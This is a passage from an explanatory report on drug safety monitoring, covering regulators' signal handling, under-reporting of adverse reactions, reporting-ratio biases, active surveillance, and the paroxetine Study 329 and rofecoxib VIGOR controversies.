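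PRAC assessed 60 signals in 2025 and recommended updating the label for 26 of them, according to the EMA. It considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and was still assessing 21 at the end of the year, while the remaining signal led to a referral. PRAC therefore recommended a label update for two-thirds of the 39 signals on which it had reached an outcome.

A signal can concern a harm that is already known. Doctors had long known that clozapine, an antipsychotic, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. In 2025 PRAC assessed new evidence about this risk that could affect the precautions doctors should take. The assessment led to a revised label and a letter to health professionals.

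PRAC publishes its agendas, minutes and signal recommendations every month, and the EMA translates the recommended label wording into all official EU languages. Anyone can therefore compare a company's new label with the text the committee proposed. Under the EU regulation on changes to drug approvals, a company may also impose an urgent safety restriction after informing the authorities, and the restriction stands unless they object within 24 hours.

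### How long warnings take

The FDA's timetable from letter to label takes months, but a drug can be on sale for years before the letter. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), by Lasser, Allen and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of this delay. The study covered 548 new drugs approved in the United States between 1975 and 1999. Of these, 45 gained at least one boxed warning and 16 left the market for safety reasons. Five drugs were in both groups, so 56 drugs, or about 10%, were affected.

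That figure understates the eventual risk, because some of the drugs had been on sale for only a short time. After adjusting for this, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of gaining a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the changes came within seven years of the drug's launch.

Downing, Shah and colleagues later used a broader measure that also counted FDA safety communications. They took all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). About 32% had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Among the drugs affected, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

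These two studies do not show that warnings had become faster. Downing and colleagues timed only the first event for each drug, and a safety communication can come well before a boxed warning. They also followed drugs for a median of 11.7 years, which is too short to catch the problems that take longest to appear.

Both studies measure time from approval, so they can't show how much of a delay was spent discovering a risk and how much was spent acting on it. A five-year delay for a rare liver injury could mean that the injury took five years to become detectable, or that it was detectable after two and the company and the regulator argued about it for three more. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives some dates that help to separate these two periods for three drugs.

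| Drug and harm | US launch | FDA's first advisory | Label change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | June 2006 |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | March 2006 | November 2007 | January 2008 |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January 2008 |

For all three drugs, at least 20 months passed between launch and the FDA's first public advisory, and the label changed within five months after that. Three drugs are too few to generalise from, and the dates do not show when the company or the agency first had good evidence.

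A later study of 382 drugs that the FDA approved between 1997 and 2016 found an average of 0.68 safety-related label changes a year for drugs approved through the standard process and 0.94 for those approved through faster routes. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* reports that the drugs approved through faster routes also had a 48% higher rate of changes to the most serious parts of the label, such as boxed warnings. This is what one would expect if faster approval leaves more to learn about a drug afterwards.

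Regulators can change drug labels often without having found grave new dangers. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers American drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018, found frequent safety updates but few severe ones. Most of the severe updates strengthened boxed warnings that the drugs had carried from the start.

### What became of the FDA's signals

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) starts from safety signals rather than drug approvals. It covers all 603 potential signals that the FDA made public between 2008 and 2019 from FAERS, its adverse event database, and examines what had happened to them by December 2021.

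The FDA had resolved 413 of them. It took action in 322 of those cases (78%) and changed the label in 319. Only 59 led to a safety communication or other public announcement, so most new warnings reached doctors through the label without much publicity.

The FDA had resolved 372 of the 399 signals that were at least three years old, but only 41 of the 204 newer ones. A doctor who sees a drug on the FDA's list may therefore have to wait years to find out whether the suspicion was justified.

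Dhodapkar and colleagues then looked for outside evidence on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, 70% of which were case reports or case series. Of the resolved signals, 57 had relevant published research, but it corroborated the FDA's decision in only 17 (30%). They also checked public assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying drug safety in health insurance and medical records. Only four of the resolved signals had a Sentinel assessment, and none of those assessments supported the FDA's action.

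The other decisions may still have been right. Published studies may have been too small to detect the harm, and a regulator may reasonably warn doctors before anyone has proved that a drug is responsible. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggested that either the FDA was acting on evidence it had not published, or it needed to evaluate signals more thoroughly. An outsider cannot easily tell which explanation is right. An editorial on the study, quoted by HCPLive, called for "radical transparency about available evidence and the basis for regulatory judgments".

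### What the public can see in the United States

The public can see much of the raw data. The FDA published FAERS data quarterly until August 2025, when it moved to daily updates, according to HealthDay's *FDA now providing daily updates on adverse events* (2025). On 11 March 2026 it replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also covers vaccines. The FDA planned to extend AEMS to all the products it regulates by the end of May. Before AEMS, the agency handled about six million reports a year in seven databases.

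Anyone can search the AEMS dashboard, and researchers can download the underlying records from the FDA in quarterly files, with patients' identities removed. Outsiders can therefore repeat part of the regulator's work. One analysis of FAERS data on a group of breast cancer drugs found a proportional reporting ratio of 8.43 for ribociclib and QT prolongation, a heart rhythm disturbance. A researcher could calculate this kind of ratio for the arthritis drug without help from the company or the FDA.

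Outsiders face the same weaknesses in the data as regulators do. The FDA warns users of the dashboard that it contains many duplicate reports and that the medical details may not have been confirmed. Outsiders also see less of each case. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* raises the concern that people searching for vaccine reports will draw misleading conclusions because the results lack significant detail about what happened to the patient. To get an individual case report on a drug, a member of the public has to file a freedom of information request that includes the case number.

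The FDA must also publish its list of potential signals every quarter. The list for January to March 2026 had 20 entries. By 4 June, the FDA had decided to take no action on two and was still evaluating the other 18.

The FDA archives a list of safety signals only when it has settled every signal on it. In 2026, lists from 2015, 2016 and 2017 were still on its current page, which suggests that at least a few evaluations had been open for about nine years or more. Because the lists are public, delays like these can embarrass the agency, which could not happen if the lists were kept private.

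### Levels of access in Europe

The EU gives different groups different levels of access to its EudraVigilance database. EMA's *Access to EudraVigilance data* describes the main groups. The agency updated the access policy in April 2025 after a data protection audit.

| Who is asking | What they can see |
|---|---|
| National drug regulators in the European Economic Area | Every field of every report, including reports from studies |
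| Drug companies | Every field of the cases they submitted, and selected fields of other cases involving their own drugs |
| The World Health Organization's monitoring centre | Selected fields of cases from the European Economic Area |
| Regulators elsewhere | The same selected fields, on request |
| Doctors, patients and the general public | A smaller set of fields, from spontaneous reports only |

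The EMA gives academic researchers a separate level of access and requires them to sign a confidentiality undertaking. It can therefore share more than it publishes with people who have a reason to study the data and will accept limits on its use.

Even the lowest level is fairly detailed. By the end of 2025, the public website covered 4,525 active substances. Since 2017, visitors have been able to see lists of individual cases and a form for each one, as well as totals.

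### What stays private

Neither agency routinely publishes full case narratives or periodic safety reports, so outsiders generally can't read the company's explanation for the cases of liver failure.

The negotiation over an American label is also largely private. The FDA treats a letter proposing a change to one company's label as confidential commercial information. It may publish a letter that affects several companies, especially if it expects strong public interest. PhRMA has asked the FDA to announce nothing until the procedure is over, arguing that an early announcement makes the decision look final.

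The FDA posts every order, along with the approved labels and approval letters for brand-name drugs. But orders are rare, so doctors and patients usually see only the wording that the FDA and the company agreed on. They cannot tell whether the FDA first asked for something stronger.

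## How much harm the drug reporting system misses

The FDA's 30 reports of liver failure on the arthritis drug do not show how many patients had liver failure, because some doctors never suspected the drug and others suspected it but didn't report it. The reporting fraction is the share of harms that get reported, or one minus the under-reporting rate. If the fraction is 18%, about 170 patients had liver failure, and if it is 2%, 1,500 did. Both fractions are well within the range researchers have measured.

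### Finding the unreported cases

Researchers measure under-reporting by comparing the reporting system with a more complete count of the harm. They usually pick a hospital or a group of general practices, search intensively for adverse reactions over a set period, and check how many of those cases reached the regulator.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, looked for drug-related cases of sudden kidney injury at a French university hospital in the first half of 2019. They searched discharge data and medical records, and a pharmacologist judged whether a drug could have caused each injury. They found 445 drug-related cases. The national pharmacovigilance database had only 36 from the same hospital and period, although French law requires health professionals to report adverse reactions.

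The search had also missed some cases, since only 27 of those 36 were among the 445. The researchers therefore estimated the total using capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. The search had found 27 of the 36 reported cases, or 75%. If it was equally good at finding unreported cases, the 445 were 75% of the total:

Estimated total = (445 × 36) / 27 ≈ 593

The 36 reports were about 6.1% of this total, so the under-reporting rate was about 94%.

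The calculation assumes that a case's chance of appearing in one source is unrelated to its chance of appearing in the other. If severe injuries are easier to find in both, the two lists overlap more than the calculation assumes, and the estimated total is too low. Severity did affect reporting. Of the cases found in either source, 19 of the 93 most severe had reached the database (20%), compared with nine of the 262 mildest (3%).

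Rey and colleagues also included injuries with only a "possible" link to a drug, and a stricter standard would have given a smaller total. Nearly a third of the suspected drugs were diuretics, which doctors already know can affect the kidneys. A regulator learns much less from another report about a diuretic than from a report about a new drug.

### The 94% estimate

The standard estimate comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies used many methods and produced 43 estimates. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Under-reporting did not differ significantly between hospitals and general practices.

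Some of the studies looked separately at serious reactions.

| Type of study | Median under-reporting rate |
|---|---|
| General practice, all reactions (5 studies) | 95% |
| General practice, more serious or severe reactions (5 studies) | 80% |
| Hospital, more serious or severe reactions (5 studies) | 95% |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs (19 studies) | 85% |

Doctors in general practice seem to report serious reactions more often than minor ones, but they still did not report most serious ones. The hospital studies do not show that doctors there report serious reactions more often.

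The 94% figure is a median across studies, and any particular drug may be far from it, so multiplying every count of reports by about 17 would not give reliable totals. The right multiplier would be 5.6 at one end of the interquartile range and 50 at the other, and a quarter of the results lie beyond each end.

The 94% figure is the share of injuries that go unreported, not the share of drug dangers that regulators fail to discover. If a drug injures 1,000 people and 60 reports arrive, regulators probably still have enough reports to find the problem. Some of the missing reports would also have been of little use. Swiss law, for example, requires health professionals to report only reactions that are serious or not yet on the label, so a doctor doesn't have to report ordinary nausea from a drug known to cause it.

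### Newer estimates

In *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017), Alatawi and Hansen used surveys of outpatient care to estimate how many people took a drug, rather than looking for individual patients. They then compared the number of reports in FAERS with the number expected from known rates of harm. For instance, if a million people take a drug that harms one user in 1,000, there should be about 1,000 cases, and 200 reports would mean a reporting fraction of 20%.

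For statins, which lower cholesterol, the reporting fraction ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For biologics, medicines made from living cells, it ranged from 0.002% to more than 100%. For drugs that become toxic when the dose is slightly too high, it ranged from 20% to more than 100%. A true reporting fraction can't exceed 100%, so some estimates of use or expected harm must have been too low, or some reports must have been duplicates or mistaken. The method is rough, but these errors are unlikely to explain differences of a thousandfold or more.

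For serious reactions to biologics and to drugs with a narrow safe dose range, FAERS had 20% to 33% of the minimum number of cases expected. This is better than the 2006 median, but it still misses at least two-thirds of cases.

Reporting also varies widely for severe skin reactions, which are hard to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches in sheets. Only 4% of the episodes had been reported to the national programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

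The most recent evidence comes from four Swiss hospitals. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, searched the hospitals' diagnosis codes for admissions in the second half of 2023 that a drug might have caused. They reviewed 814 patient charts, confirmed 200 cases and reported them all to the regulator. They estimated that the hospitals had about 500 drug-related admissions a year. Between 2018 and 2022, the hospitals had sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year.

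Eighteen reports out of 500 cases would be 3.6%, and the real fraction was probably lower, because the 18 included reactions that had not caused an admission. However, 28% of the confirmed cases were acute poisonings, which doctors may not think to report, even though the European definition of an adverse reaction covers abuse and abnormal doses.

More reports arrive now than in 2006, but that does not prove that a larger share of adverse reactions is being reported. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the growth in Europe's database seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions after legal changes in 2012. The paper also describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown.

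### Late reports from companies

These figures include cases that drug companies never hear about, so they don't measure how well companies obey the law. If a doctor never mentions a case of liver failure to anyone, the company can't report it. A company could forward every case it hears about on time, and the regulator could still miss 94% of the harm.

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined whether companies met the 15-day deadline for more than 1.6 million expedited reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. Companies sent 160,383 of them late, or 9.94%, according to the medical journal AJMC. Of the late reports, 40,464 involved a patient's death.

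Companies were slower to report when the patient had died. They sent about 88% of the reports involving a death on time, compared with about 91% of the others. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, adds that almost 6% of the reports involving a death took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of the others. These differences are small, but one would expect companies to report deaths fastest.

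The researchers disagreed somewhat about why companies reported late. Iván Marinovic told Andrews that companies were "systematically violating the regulations", and the team saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months. Pinar Karaca-Mandic suggested in *Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA* (2015) that companies might want to verify a case before reporting it, especially a death. That could explain the pattern without any intent to hide harm, but it would not excuse the companies, because they can report a case on time and send the results of an investigation later.

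The 10% figure covers only reports that arrived, so the study can't show how many reports companies never sent, whether through carelessness or on purpose. The figure also relies on the dates that companies gave. A company can avoid the deadline by misstating when it learned of a case or by classifying a serious reaction as non-serious, and the FDA has sent warning letters about both practices.

Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, said no company had faced disciplinary action for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills urged the FDA to start using its existing power to withdraw approval from the worst offenders' drugs.

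The researchers suggested imposing tougher penalties and encouraging doctors and patients to report directly to the FDA. In 2013 only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports reached the agency that way. Direct reports avoid the delay and give inspectors something to compare with the company's own records.

### Why doctors and patients do not report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals fail to report. It sorted the reasons using the "seven deadly sins", a scheme that the British physician William Inman proposed in 1976, with some later additions to the scheme. The most common reasons were:

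| Reason | Studies that mention it (of 65) | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 56 | 38% |
| Lack of time, motivation or interest | 55 | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe and their serious reactions already known | 30 | 29% |
| Reluctance to report a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was responsible | 22 | 34% |
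| No reporting form available | 22 | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Belief that one case makes no difference | 18 | 24% |

Several of these reasons are misunderstandings of the system, which exists to collect mere suspicions about drugs whose dangers are not fully known. Fear of lawsuits is less common than confusion or lack of time. Age, sex and professional background made little difference.

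People gave these reasons in surveys, so they may not be the real ones. A doctor may find it easier to blame a missing form than to admit a lack of interest. Still, the results had barely changed since the same group's 2009 review.

Many patients don't know that they can report. Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues (2017), in *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, found seven surveys that measured this. About 75% of participants were unaware of the reporting system, with a range of 44% to 94%. Others did not know whether they or their doctor should report. Some British patients found the paper form long and awkward, and the online form sometimes lost what they had entered. In Uganda and Nepal, some patients could not afford the postage.

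Patients who reported often wanted to spare others the same experience, and many also wanted a reply. The Dutch authority sends a personal response to each report, and patients there did not complain of a lack of feedback, though some in Britain did.

Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies and again found that lack of knowledge was the most common reason for not reporting, appearing in ten of them. In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report. A regulator that relies on patients' reports may therefore hear less about drugs used mainly by less-educated people.

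### What missing reports do to a signal

Missing reports do not necessarily distort the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), because it compares shares of reports. If the same fraction *r* of every kind of harm reaches the database, *r* cancels out:

PRR = [ra/(ra + rb)] / [rc/(rc + rd)] = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The arthritis drug had 30 reports of liver failure among its 1,000 reports, and a PRR of 9.9. If only a tenth as many reports of every kind had arrived, the drug would have three among 100, and its PRR would still be 9.9. But the evidence would be much weaker, because the 95% confidence interval would widen from 6.8–14.3 to about 3.1–31.9 and the drug would only just meet the usual minimum of three cases.

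Underreporting also delays investigations. If regulators need three reports before they look into a problem, on average 3/*r* patients will have been harmed by the time the third arrives. Suppose the arthritis drug causes 40 cases of liver failure a year.

| Reporting fraction | Average number harmed by the third report | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 4 weeks |
| 18% | 17 | 5 months |
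| 6% | 50 | 15 months |
| 2% | 150 | 3 years and 9 months |

A company that then takes another three months to forward a report adds to the wait.

A drug with few users may never get a third report. Suppose a drug for a rare disease harms 20 people. If each case has a 6% chance of being reported, the chance of getting at least three reports is only about 12%. The PRR might be accurate on average, but there would be too few reports to calculate it with any confidence.

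Reporting fractions are not uniform, of course. van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, worked out which differences matter. They used the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR. If each of the four counts has its own reporting fraction, then:

Reported odds ratio = true odds ratio × (rₐ × r_d) / (r_b × r_c)

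If doctors report every reaction to new drugs twice as often as reactions to old ones, rₐ and r_b both double and the effect cancels. If they report liver failure five times as often as other reactions, whatever the drug, rₐ and r_c both increase fivefold and the effect cancels again. The bias comes from doctors being unusually likely or unlikely to report this particular reaction with this particular drug.

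The PRR behaves almost the same way. Here is what happens to the arthritis drug's PRR when reporting changes.

| Change in reporting | Liver failure, arthritis drug | Other reactions, arthritis drug | Liver failure, other drugs | Other reactions, other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 970 | 300 | 98,700 | 9.9 |
| Half as many reports on the arthritis drug | 15 | 485 | 300 | 98,700 | 9.9 |
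| Five times as many reports of liver failure, for all drugs | 150 | 970 | 1,500 | 98,700 | 8.9 |
| A tenth as many reports of liver failure on the arthritis drug only | 3 | 970 | 300 | 98,700 | 1.0 |

The signal is gone in the last row. This could happen if doctors assumed that liver failure in arthritis patients came from the painkillers those patients also take.

van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as a real example. Doctors rarely report it after chemotherapy, because patients expect it and need the treatment. They report it fairly often with terbinafine, an antifungal that people commonly take for unsightly nails. Comparing the two drugs' reports would therefore understate the link between chemotherapy and hair loss and exaggerate terbinafine's.

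Publicity can create a false signal. Another hypothetical drug has 1,000 reports, including three of liver failure, about the number expected by chance. A newspaper story then prompts doctors to report five times as many of its liver failure cases. The count rises to 15 and the PRR to 4.9, which easily meets the usual criteria, though the drug is no more dangerous than before. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls this the notoriety effect and notes that it can spread to similar drugs. Reports also tend to increase just after a drug's launch and then decline, so a falling count doesn't necessarily mean the drug has become safer.

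No statistical method can fully correct for uneven reporting using the database alone, because the database doesn't show what fraction of reactions is reported. An analyst needs outside knowledge about how doctors handle a particular drug and reaction. Some error is tolerable when the signal is strong, however. Van der Heijden and colleagues found an odds ratio of 10.8 for severe allergic reactions to the painkiller diclofenac, and thought uneven reporting alone was unlikely to have produced so large a figure.

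The reports that do arrive are often incomplete. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* used FAERS data from 2004 to 2025, and 42% of the reports lacked the patient's age. The main analysis flagged 31 reactions, but only 21 of these met the criteria when the researchers excluded incomplete records.

### How 15 reports stopped a vaccine

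A reporting system can miss most cases and still work. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system, VAERS, had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and can block it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

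Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and intussusception sometimes occurs in unvaccinated infants. The CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after vaccination. Only 12 of the 15 VAERS reports were of cases from that week, so a simple comparison would have suggested no problem.

But the CDC knew that VAERS missed cases, so the true number was probably well above 12. Most of the reported cases had followed the first dose, and early results from studies that actively looked for cases also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. CDC researchers later compared infants who had intussusception with healthy ones and estimated that the vaccine caused about one case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated.

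RotaShield is good evidence that a small number of reports can be enough to reveal a harm, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Intussusception is rare, dramatic and easy to diagnose, and the cases clustered within days of a dose that doctors had on record. A few cases had also appeared in the trials, so the label mentioned the condition and officials were watching for it.

If a million older people take a drug that raises their risk of heart attack by 30%, and 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack that year anyway, the drug causes 3,000 more. This is far more harm than RotaShield did, but no doctor can tell which heart attacks the drug caused. Most doctors would blame age, smoking or high blood pressure and have no reason to file a report.

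### Getting more people to report

In the Cochrane review *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (2024), Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues searched for studies of what increases reporting. They found 15, with about 62,000 participants, all in large hospitals in high-income countries.

The best-supported approach, an education session combined with a reminder card and a report form, roughly tripled the number of reports (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9 times). The effect was larger for the reports regulators need most. Reports of unexpected reactions increased 4.7 times and reports about new drugs 8.7 times, though only two studies measured the increase for new drugs.

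In one study, putting questions about adverse reactions on the standard hospital discharge form doubled reporting. The reviewers could not tell whether emails, financial incentives, fines or links in electronic records affected reporting.

They rated even the results for education and discharge forms as low-certainty. None of the 15 studies measured how many reports were false, so false reports may account for some of the increase. García-Abeijon and colleagues add that the effect of training wears off, and they recommend repeating the training. If the reporting fraction starts at 6%, tripling it gives 18%. On average, the third report of a harm would then arrive after about 17 cases instead of 50. That would be a big improvement, even though the system would still miss more than four-fifths of the harm.

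Weber and colleagues got a much larger increase in reports in Switzerland by screening patient charts instead of waiting for doctors to remember to report. Screening a chart took a median of one minute, and compiling and sending a report took eight, so the 200 reports took roughly 40 hours. The researchers expect language models to reduce this time further by finding the suspected drug in the discharge letter. Their method still depends on a doctor having linked the illness to a drug, because the diagnosis codes come from what the doctor wrote.

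### Searching health records directly

Active surveillance does not depend on anyone suspecting that a drug caused harm. The 2007 law that let the FDA order label changes also required the agency to build an active surveillance system. The FDA began with a pilot and launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016.

Sentinel uses insurance claims and medical records, which stay with the insurers and health systems. To study the arthritis drug, FDA scientists would define which prescriptions count as using it and which diagnosis codes count as liver failure. They would also choose a comparison group, such as patients starting an older arthritis drug. Each organisation would run the same program on its own records and send back summary results, normally without identifying any patients.

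The FDA would then know how many people took each drug and how many of them had liver failure, so it could compare actual rates and adjust for differences in age and other illnesses. It could also study the heart attacks that no doctor would report, because the records include them whether or not anyone blames the drug.

Sentinel's pilot proved useful with dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. The agency soon received many reports of serious bleeding, far more than for warfarin, the older alternative. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it, which biased the comparison against dabigatran. In 2012 the FDA announced that, in the pilot's data, bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin.

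The first analysis did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 a larger FDA study of Medicare patients found that dabigatran caused more bleeding in the stomach and bowel than warfarin, but fewer strokes, less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths. Health records solve the problem of missing reports, but researchers still have to work out whether the drug caused a difference in outcomes.

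Active surveillance also detected a risk from RotaTeq, one of the vaccines that replaced RotaShield. A trial of about 70,000 infants had found no increase in intussusception, but the Sentinel pilot later detected about 1.5 extra cases for every 100,000 infants who received a first dose, a risk far smaller than RotaShield's. The FDA added the finding to the label, and doctors continued to use the vaccine.

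Sentinel has not replaced spontaneous reports. It works best when someone already suspects a particular harm, and that suspicion often comes from a report. Sentinel also can't detect a harm that patients never see a doctor about, or one that doctors record under a code too vague to search for.

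## Drugs whose private evidence and public account diverged

The manufacturers of the antidepressant paroxetine, the painkiller rofecoxib and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone had evidence of harm from their own trials, but doctors and patients got a more reassuring account. Some of this evidence stayed inside the company, and some reached a regulator months or years before the public heard about it.

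### Paroxetine and Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, sold paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. In the 1990s it tested the drug on depressed adolescents in a trial called Study 329. The 275 patients took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. Paroxetine was no more effective than the placebo. In another trial, Study 377, the patients on the placebo did better than those on paroxetine.

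The company knew both results by 1998. A leaked internal document, described in the Canadian Medical Association Journal (2004), recommended managing the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". The company planned to present positive data from Study 329 at a conference that November.

The full paper came out in a leading child psychiatry journal in 2001. Its authors called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on documents released in litigation, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft, with limited input from the named authors. The named authors have denied that the paper was ghostwritten.

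Doshi (2015) recounts in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* that an FDA officer reviewed Study 329 in 2002 and judged it "a failed trial". GSK's marketing had described the same study as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". In 2002, according to New York's attorney general, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. The FDA had not approved the drug for these patients, but doctors may prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, known as "off-label" prescribing.

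The official information was accurate but not very helpful. Sasich (2015), in *Paroxetine and Study 329*, points out that since 1998 the FDA's website had shown that paroxetine was not proven safe and effective in children. GSK's British label advised against using it in children because "safety and efficacy have not been established in this population". That wording could describe either a drug that nobody had tested in children or one that had failed its trials. A doctor who read the label and then the 2001 paper could reasonably have concluded that new research had since established the drug's safety and efficacy.

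In May 2003, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received trial data showing more suicidal behaviour among under-18s who took paroxetine than among those who took a placebo, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. The MHRA barred the drug's use in under-18s the next month. In October 2004, the FDA issued an advisory that antidepressants of this type might pose a suicide risk in adolescents.

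On 2 June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, alleging that the company had conducted at least five studies of paroxetine in children and adolescents but released only one. It was the first lawsuit to argue that suppressing negative trial results was illegal, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*.

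Fox News reported that GSK called the charges "unfounded". A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, meetings and letters to health professionals. Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) adds that GSK had disclosed the results of all its paediatric trials to the FDA. Even if all this is true, a doctor is much more likely to see a journal article that sales staff promote than a conference poster.

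GSK settled that August, saying it wanted to avoid a long and costly case. It paid $2.5 million, less than a day's sales of Paxil, and agreed to put summaries of its trials in a public register by a set deadline. It had already announced plans for a register two weeks after Spitzer sued. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* reports that the consent order required the register to cover trials completed after 27 December 2000 and any earlier ones likely to affect a doctor's judgement.

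The British investigation took four and a half years and ended in March 2008 without a prosecution. According to MM+M, the MHRA explained that the law at the time did not clearly require companies to report safety information from trials of unapproved uses. *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (Jackson, 2009) describes this as a gap in a duty of candour that people had assumed companies owed the regulator. The government promised to tighten the law.

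GSK (2008) denied withholding anything. It had run nine paediatric trials over eight years, with no suicides, and said none on its own showed a clinically meaningful increase in suicidal thinking or attempts. The increase appeared only when the company pooled all the results, and it then told regulators. GSK said the MHRA had confirmed this point. But The Independent's *Drugs giant attacked over dangers of anti-depressant drug* (2008) reported that the MHRA still thought GSK should have raised the alarm earlier.

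Part of GSK's defence depends on how its staff classified the events in each trial. In 2015 independent researchers published *Restoring Study 329*, a reanalysis based on the company's trial documents. Scores on a depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, and the differences between the trial's three groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.20). According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the researchers checked the original case forms for 34% of the patients and found suicidal behaviour recorded under milder terms such as "mood lability".

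The researcher Jon Jureidini told IFLScience that the reanalysis found 11 patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour in the paroxetine group and one in the placebo group. The groups were about the same size, so a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the new classification is right, GSK could have noticed a problem in this one trial without waiting to pool nine trials. GSK responded that the suicide risk was already well known and that labels had carried warnings for more than a decade.

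In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to promoting paroxetine with misleading statements about its safety in children. The journal attached no formal notice to the 2001 paper until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed the suit because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article was a consumer good under the law the suit relied on (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). The journal's own review was still under way.

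### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach, and Merck wanted to show that its drug was safer. In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel problems. But 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. The FDA received the results in June 2000.

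The VIGOR researchers suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that the trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. Still, to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

The published account of the VIGOR trial was slightly more favourable to rofecoxib than the data the FDA had. The paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group instead of 20. The journal's editors issued an expression of concern in December 2005, after learning from a memo disclosed in litigation that at least two of the authors had known about the three missing cases months before publication. The authors replied that these heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date for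 counting heart problems, but the trial had kept counting stomach problems for another month.

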